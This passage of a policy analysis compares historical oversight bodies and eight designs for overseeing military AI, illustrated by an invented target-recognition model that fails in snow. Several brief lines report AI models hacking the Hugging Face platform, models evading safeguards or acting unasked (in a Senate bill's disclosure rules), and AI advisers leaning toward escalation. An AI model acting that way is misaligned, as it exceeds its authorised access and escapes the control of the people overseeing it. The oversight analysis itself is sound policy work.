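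The commissioner publishes an annual report that must include the number of errors agencies made in using their powers. The prime minister can remove passages that would harm national security, but the public must be told that something was removed. The reports also describe some serious errors, such as cases in which police searched innocent people's homes because someone had mistyped an internet address. The counts include errors by the secret agencies, and publishing them does not seem to have helped Britain's enemies.

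Agencies report many of the errors themselves, so an agency with a high count may be more honest than others, not more careless. The counts also miss errors that agencies don't report. In 2019 MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, told the commissioner that it had not been following the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. Some MI5 officials had known about the problem for years, and the inspectors had not found it.

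The commissioner then sent in inspectors, severely criticized MI5 and made further warrants depend on improvements. A lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty made many of the details public, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The commissioner had failed to detect the problem but, unlike an adviser, could put strong pressure on MI5 to fix it.

### Why some bodies were sturdier

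| Body | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Publication | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety board | Broad in law, shrinking in practice | Separate agency | Can demand reports, but only advises on safety | Recommendations; site reports suspended | One member left of five |
| Naval Reactors | Complete | Part of the Navy and the Energy Department; director has an eight-year term | Controls design, training and operation | Radiation figures, few operating details | Intact after its founder's removal |
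| SUBSAFE | Complete, within its scope | Part of the Navy, but separate from budget and schedule | Can keep a submarine from diving | Very little | Intact since 1963 |
| PCLOB | Broad, for counterterrorism | Separate agency, but the president removed members | Only advises | Detailed reports, with newly declassified facts | Lost its quorum in 2025 |
| UK commissioner | Broad | Senior judge whom Parliament protects | Can block warrants | Yearly error counts | Intact, with no known attempt to disable it |

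Formal independence does not predict which bodies lasted. The two American boards are separate agencies, and both have lost their quorums. The two naval bodies have kept their powers for more than 60 years, although they are inside the organization they police and so are not cleared overseers in the usual sense. They are independent only of the people who have to deliver a ship on time and within budget. That may be enough to prevent a leak, but it would help much less against a policy that the whole Navy wanted, which is the sort of problem PCLOB was supposed to catch.

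A better predictor is what happens when the overseer is absent. If nobody signs the certificate, the submarine stays in port. If British judges stopped approving warrants, the agencies could not lawfully start most of their interceptions, so ministers have a strong reason to keep the judges' posts filled. But vacancies on an advisory board help the officials it is supposed to watch, because their work can continue without it. If the nuclear safety board has no quorum, Pantex keeps working on weapons.

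Veto power has its own risks. It can delay something urgent, which is why Britain allows emergency warrants. Exceptions can also defeat the purpose of a rule, as when the Navy let *Scorpion* sail with its safety work unfinished. And the people with the veto may hardly ever use it. British judges refuse very few warrants, and outsiders can't easily tell whether this is because the applications are careful or because the judges are lenient.

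Publication probably matters most for advisory bodies, because embarrassment is almost the only pressure they can apply. In 2019, Congress required twice-yearly reports. The Energy Department still refused the safety board's requests, but through the reports the board could tell Congress and the public exactly what it had asked for and who had refused, even when it had only one member.

This evidence comes from five bodies, two of which belong to the same navy. With so few cases and five measures, a pattern could easily appear by chance. The two weakened boards lost their quorums in the same month under the same president, so these losses may be one political event rather than two separate failures. The British commissioner has existed only since 2017 and has not faced a government determined to abolish the office. The selection may also be skewed, because people study watchdogs that did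 something notable. A watchdog that quietly approved whatever its agency wanted, or one so secret that hardly anyone knows it exists, would be missing from the table.

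## Oversight designs for defense and security AI

Proposals for overseeing military AI range from tighter internal rules to an independent safety board. Eight designs cover most of that range, and they are easiest to compare by considering how each would handle the same failure.

### A model that fails in snow

Suppose the Army buys a model that identifies vehicles in drone footage. Testers score it on 2,000 images, each showing one vehicle. It correctly identifies the vehicle in 1,843 of the 1,900 images without snow (97%), but in only 40 of the 100 images with snow. The overall score is 94%, above the pass mark of 90%, and nobody calculates the snow score separately. The Army's rules also require a winter field trial, but on September 1 an official waives it so that troops can have the model by October 1.

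The units then move north. By January, four images in five contain snow, and the model is right about 51% of the time (0.2 × 97% + 0.8 × 40%). On January 10, a sergeant notices that the model has labeled a snow-covered bus as an armored vehicle.

The example is invented but plausible, given the Pentagon's reported trouble with Maven in snow. The sergeant knows on January 10 under every design, but the designs differ in who else finds out, whether they do so before winter, and whether they can stop the Army from using the model.

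### Internal oversight only

If the chain of command is the only overseer, a sergeant who notices a problem with the model tells the unit's commander, who can stop using it that afternoon. No other design allows a faster stop. This design also adds almost no cost and gives outsiders no information they could leak.

But other units have the same model. They will hear about the bus incident only if the commander tells the program office, which buys and maintains the model, and the office warns them. The official who waived the winter trial has a reason to treat the incident as a one-off.

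This is roughly the American approach under NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum. Congress may strengthen it. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons. The new policies would also cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, so a program that only suggests targets could no longer fall outside them. The policies would have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and quick retesting.

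Everyone applying those policies would still work for the Pentagon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a similar arrangement in the White House's review of commercial models, where the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Internal oversight has a mixed record. The Navy's own SUBSAFE engineers have kept its submarines safe, but the missile officers at Malmstrom hid a serious violation from their superiors.

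### Baseline rules with published exceptions

The Just Security essay proposed a common baseline with narrow exceptions. Under that baseline, the Army would have to test the model in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation before using it.

The essay's facial recognition example resembles the snow problem. The technology misidentifies people of color and women more often than others, so a good overall score can hide a bad score for a particular group. Just Security noted that by 2023, police use of the technology had led to six reported false arrests of Black people.

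In the snow case, an independent reviewer would see the test results in September and might well ask how the model performs where the Army plans to use it. The Army would have to publish the exception for the winter trial, perhaps listing it as one waived testing requirement for an unnamed system. Whether anyone could block the model depends on the rules. Under OMB's civilian rules, for instance, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

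The design takes staff time and may delay each system by weeks. Defense officials who want weapons sooner would object, although the Pentagon could not show in 2008 that environmental rules had made its forces less ready. Someone also has to apply baseline rules, as VA's chat tools showed.

### Public rules and classified tests

A more modest proposal is to publish the rules and keep the test content secret. Neil Chilson and the coalition that wrote to the president in September want this for the White House's frontier AI framework. So does Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, who told Mitchell that the country should not have to choose between security and transparency. She added that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a company's model "in the penalty box," which suggests companies would also benefit from public rules.

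Under this design, anyone could read that the Army requires a winter trial and lets an official waive it. A retired drone operator might point out that a model can pass on its overall score despite a serious weakness. But outsiders would not learn that the Army had skipped the trial or that the model was failing, and the design would give nobody new the power to stop the model's use.

Publishing rules poses little security risk. An enemy might learn something from a detailed list of test conditions, especially from the conditions it leaves out, so that list could stay secret while the rest is public. The Pentagon evidently accepts that rules can be public, because it has published its directive on autonomous weapons since 2012.

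### Cleared outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, wants outside experts with clearances to check the government's work. Its proposal relies on federally funded research and development centers, which universities and nonprofit organizations run for the government under long-term agreements. Federation of American Scientists names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
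- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Under the proposal, the Pentagon would designate qualified centers as third-party assessors for the classified review of frontier models, but federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, already works this way, with outside assessors examining a service before officials authorize it. After consulting NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

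The centers do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, because their agreements restrict outside work. The extra assessment would take time and money, but the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

The proposal concerns hacking ability, but the same arrangement could work for weapons. In the snow case, an assessor with the full test results could find the 40% score in September, but only by looking for it. A spot check of 60 random images would include only about three with snow, too few to reveal much. If the assessor found the problem, it could warn the Army but not stop it.

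Engineers at Sandia, a federally funded research center, found that some nuclear weapons were dangerous, but the Pentagon was slow to fix them. A similar center reviewing defense AI would likely also find dangers and face delays in getting them fixed.

### A standing safety board

Unlike an assessor, which works on what an agency sends it, a standing board can choose what to investigate. Just Security proposed that Congress create a body for AI similar to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The nuclear weapons safety board is a closer model for overseeing weapons that might fail.

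Board staff with regular access might see the test results in September. But if they don't hear about the bus until January, the board might not send the Pentagon a draft recommendation until February 1. On the nuclear board's timetable, the final version could then come out on March 3 at the earliest, and the secretary could take until April 17 to reply, or June 1 with an extension, when the snow might have melted. The process suits lasting problems, such as pass marks that ignore weather, much better than emergencies.

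The public version would leave out the classified details but might say that the Army should report test scores separately for each kind of terrain and weather. Only the Pentagon could stop the model unless Congress gave the board that power.

A board needs permanent expert staff. The nuclear board's $45 million budget request gives an idea of the cost, though military AI is spread across many more places than nuclear weapons plants. Officials would probably object, as the Department of Energy did, that a board blurs responsibility for safety. A board can also lose its quorum, as the nuclear and surveillance boards did.

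### Exemptions that expire

Congress could make exemptions harder to forget without creating a new body, by requiring officials to count them, report them with reasons, and renew them or let them lapse. The Biden administration's national security framework required reports on waivers, and presidential exemptions from the hazardous waste law last only a year.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a partial model for oversight in an unrelated section on quantum computers. The Pentagon could not develop or acquire a quantum computer without validating it under a new policy. The defense secretary could waive this requirement for a specific machine, but would have to send the congressional defense committees a written notice and justification within 15 days. The draft sets no expiration date for these waivers and does not require the secretary to publish them.

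If the same deadline applied to AI, the committees would hear by September 16 that the Army had waived the winter trial. They could ask why the Army was sending an untested model north, though they would not know that the model fails in snow. If waivers lasted 90 days, this one would expire on November 30. Just as winter began, the Army would have to test the model, stop using it or defend the waiver again.

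This adds only a small burden, mainly paperwork, though commanders may object to renewing waivers in the middle of a campaign. But it covers only duties that officials formally lift. If the Army's rules had never mentioned winter, there would have been no waiver to report. Renewals can also become routine, as they may have at Groom Lake.

### Incident reporting

Tests will miss some faults, so oversight also has to include a way to learn from failures in the field. Section 1501 of the House draft would create one incident reporting program for the whole Defense Department. In the House Armed Services Committee's text, an incident includes unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a material loss of performance, and a near miss that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

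The program would work as follows:

1. Someone reports an incident or a vulnerability to an official whom the secretary designates. Reporting must be "prompt," but the draft sets no deadline.
2. The official decides whether the problem needs a response from the whole department, one program or a local unit.
3. For a departmental or program-level problem, the official coordinates a response, such as retesting the model or restricting where troops may use it.
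4. For a departmental problem, there must also be a written plan to correct it. Someone must confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place before troops continue to use the system.
5. Each year from 2027 through 2031, the secretary sends the defense committees the number of reports, the main trends and the corrective actions. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

In the snow case, the official could hear from the sergeant within days and restrict the model in every unit. What the draft requires next depends on how the official classifies the problem. If the official calls the bus a local problem, the draft requires no correction plan and no check before the Army continues using the model. Even for a departmental problem, the draft requires confirmation only of "the mitigation measures, if any," which may allow a plan with no such measures.

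The committees would see totals and trends, not the sergeant's report. The public would see even less unless Congress published the unclassified version.

The draft protects service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith. The department may not punish them "on the basis of that report alone." The word "alone" weakens this protection, because a commander who resented a sergeant's report could still punish the sergeant by also citing a late form or an untidy uniform.

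Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's analysis for contractors, also finds the protection weaker than companies may hope for. It objects that the draft's definitions are extremely broad, that the draft does not define "harm," and that it is unclear who must report. Companies might hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness could become a report. That would be a problem because early access helps testers, but the rules could reduce it by treating faults in prototypes differently from faults in the field.

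The draft also calls for a way to get relevant logs quickly. The July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows the value of such logs. According to Mitchell, Hugging Face was able to count 17,600 hacking actions by two models between July 9 and July 13.

A separate Senate bill would require reports from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a flaw or worrying behavior after discovering that it is material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked, and certify every 90 days that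 their information was still accurate.

If the vehicle model's maker concluded on January 25 that the snow problem was material, it would have to tell the Pentagon by February 1. But a company may not be able to see how its model performs on a classified network and might learn of the problem only from the Army, so the two bills would work better together.

Neither is law. The House program was still in the defense bill that the committee approved in June, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The full House narrowly passed its bill in July but also arranged to attach a voter ID measure that had stalled in the Senate, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). On December 3, Senate leader John Thune took a procedural step toward passing the defense bill in the same package as a stopgap spending bill. He said the text of a deal might appear that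 weekend, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The public does not yet know whether negotiators kept the incident program.

History supports the basic idea, since Sandia's leading safety engineers worked for decades without the Pentagon's long list of nuclear incidents.

### Disclosure on a fixed date

Some secrets lose their value to an enemy fairly quickly, so the government could promise to publish a model's known faults two years after troops first use it, unless an official outside the program grants a single extension. The public would then learn about the snow problem long after that knowledge could affect the Army's decisions.

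Late disclosure could still matter. If soldiers had attacked the bus, the victims' families would learn why. Other developers could check their own models. The official who waives a winter trial would know that people will read about it, perhaps while the official is still in the job.

Classification rules already contain a slow version of this, but a model would be obsolete by the time its records came up for release after 25 years. Goldsboro and Hanford show how much can go uncorrected in the meantime.

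The main objection is that the Army's next model may have the same weakness, which is a good reason to allow an extension. Old reports could also reveal more when read together, as the Pentagon's testing office fears. Someone has to read each document before its release, so the design takes more work than it first appears to.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who else learns of the problem, and when | Who can stop the model | Main cost or risk |
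|---|---|---|---|
| Internal oversight only | Superiors, from January 10 if the unit reports it | Commanders and the program office | Bad news may not travel |
| Baseline rules, published exceptions | Independent reviewer, perhaps in September; the public sees only the waiver | The Army, which may have a duty to stop | Staff time and delay |
| Public rules, classified tests | Nobody new | Nobody new | Hints to an enemy |
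| Cleared outside assessors | Research center, perhaps in September | The Pentagon | Assessment time; dependence on the Pentagon |
| Standing safety board | Board, by January or earlier; the public in March | The Pentagon, unless Congress gives the board a veto | Permanent staff; empty seats |
| Exemptions that expire | Defense committees learn of the waiver by September 16, but not of the fault | The Army, when the waiver expires on November 30 | Paperwork; routine renewals |
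| Incident reporting | Central office, within days of January 10; committees in yearly totals | The central office, through restrictions | Compliance work; a sensitive database |
| Disclosure on a fixed date | The public, two years after the model enters use | Nobody new | Review before release |

### Leaks, delay, capture and vague summaries

A few assessors with clearances would add only slightly to the risk of a leak, because the Army's own testers, contractors and drone operators already know a lot about the model. Two of the best-known leaks about American surveillance came from a Justice Department lawyer and an NSA contractor, not from inspectors. A central incident database is more worrying, because a spy who got into it would have a list of weaknesses in many weapons. To limit that risk, the database could hold a short description of each incident and leave the technical details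 with the program.

Delay is a stronger objection in wartime. A unit under attack may be safer with a flawed model than with none, and an assessor hundreds of miles away is poorly placed to judge. Partial restrictions can avoid much of this problem. For example, the Army could forbid the vehicle model in snow and keep using it everywhere else. Commanders could also have an emergency exception that someone reviews within days, as British judges do with urgent surveillance warrants. But speed is also dangerous. Vincent cites research suggesting that AI models advising on military decisions lean toward escalation when time is short.

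Cleared overseers may also become too friendly with the people they oversee. The research centers rely on Pentagon funding, though not on developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists counts the centers' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. They do help with technical work, but they could also make a center reluctant to embarrass its sponsor. Congress could reduce this risk by having someone other than the program office choose the assessor and requiring the assessor to send its report to the defense committees and the program at the same time. An auditor could also recheck a random sample of the models that passed.

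Another danger is that the public version will contain nothing useful. "The model scored 94%" would be true but badly misleading. Publishing the lowest score in any tested condition, 40%, without naming the condition would be much more informative. But an enemy would then learn that the model has a serious weakness and might start looking for it, so in some cases only the committees should get the number. The public could still learn whether the model had passed in every condition in which the Army planned to use it.

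Interpreting incident totals also requires knowing how many systems there are and how much troops use them, but the House draft requires only the number of reports. Whoever writes the public version should have to weigh the public interest in disclosure before omitting anything, as section 130e requires for information about military infrastructure, and someone outside the program should check the result.

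### Which designs fit together

Most of the designs are compatible, and some depend on each other. Expiring exemptions need baseline duties, because waivers of a test can be counted only if a rule requires the test. A safety board needs incident reports to know what to investigate. Every combination includes internal oversight, because only people on site can switch off a model within minutes.

Incident reporting can conflict with disclosure on a fixed date. Soldiers may say less if they expect their statements to be published two years later, much as the Air Force feared accident witnesses would. The government could publish what went wrong and what the Army did about it, while keeping the names and statements of those who reported it confidential.

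A fairly cheap package would combine baseline duties, public rules, expiring waivers and protected incident reports. In the snow case, the committees would hear about the waived trial in September, the waiver would expire in November, and an incident report in January could lead to restrictions on the model everywhere. Adding security-cleared assessors would give the best chance of finding the fault before anyone used the model. It would make sense for them to start with systems that select targets or attack networks, because assessing every office chatbot would waste scarce expertise.

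A president could order most of these measures without Congress, but the next president could cancel them just as easily, as happened to the Biden administration's framework in June 2026. A statute would be harder to undo. It could also give someone the power to keep a model out of use before it fails, which these measures do not. Congress could borrow from SUBSAFE and forbid the Army to use a targeting model until engineers who do not control its schedule have signed for its test results under each condition. Assessors could check the signatures, and an emergency exception could let a commander use a model without the signatures for a few days.
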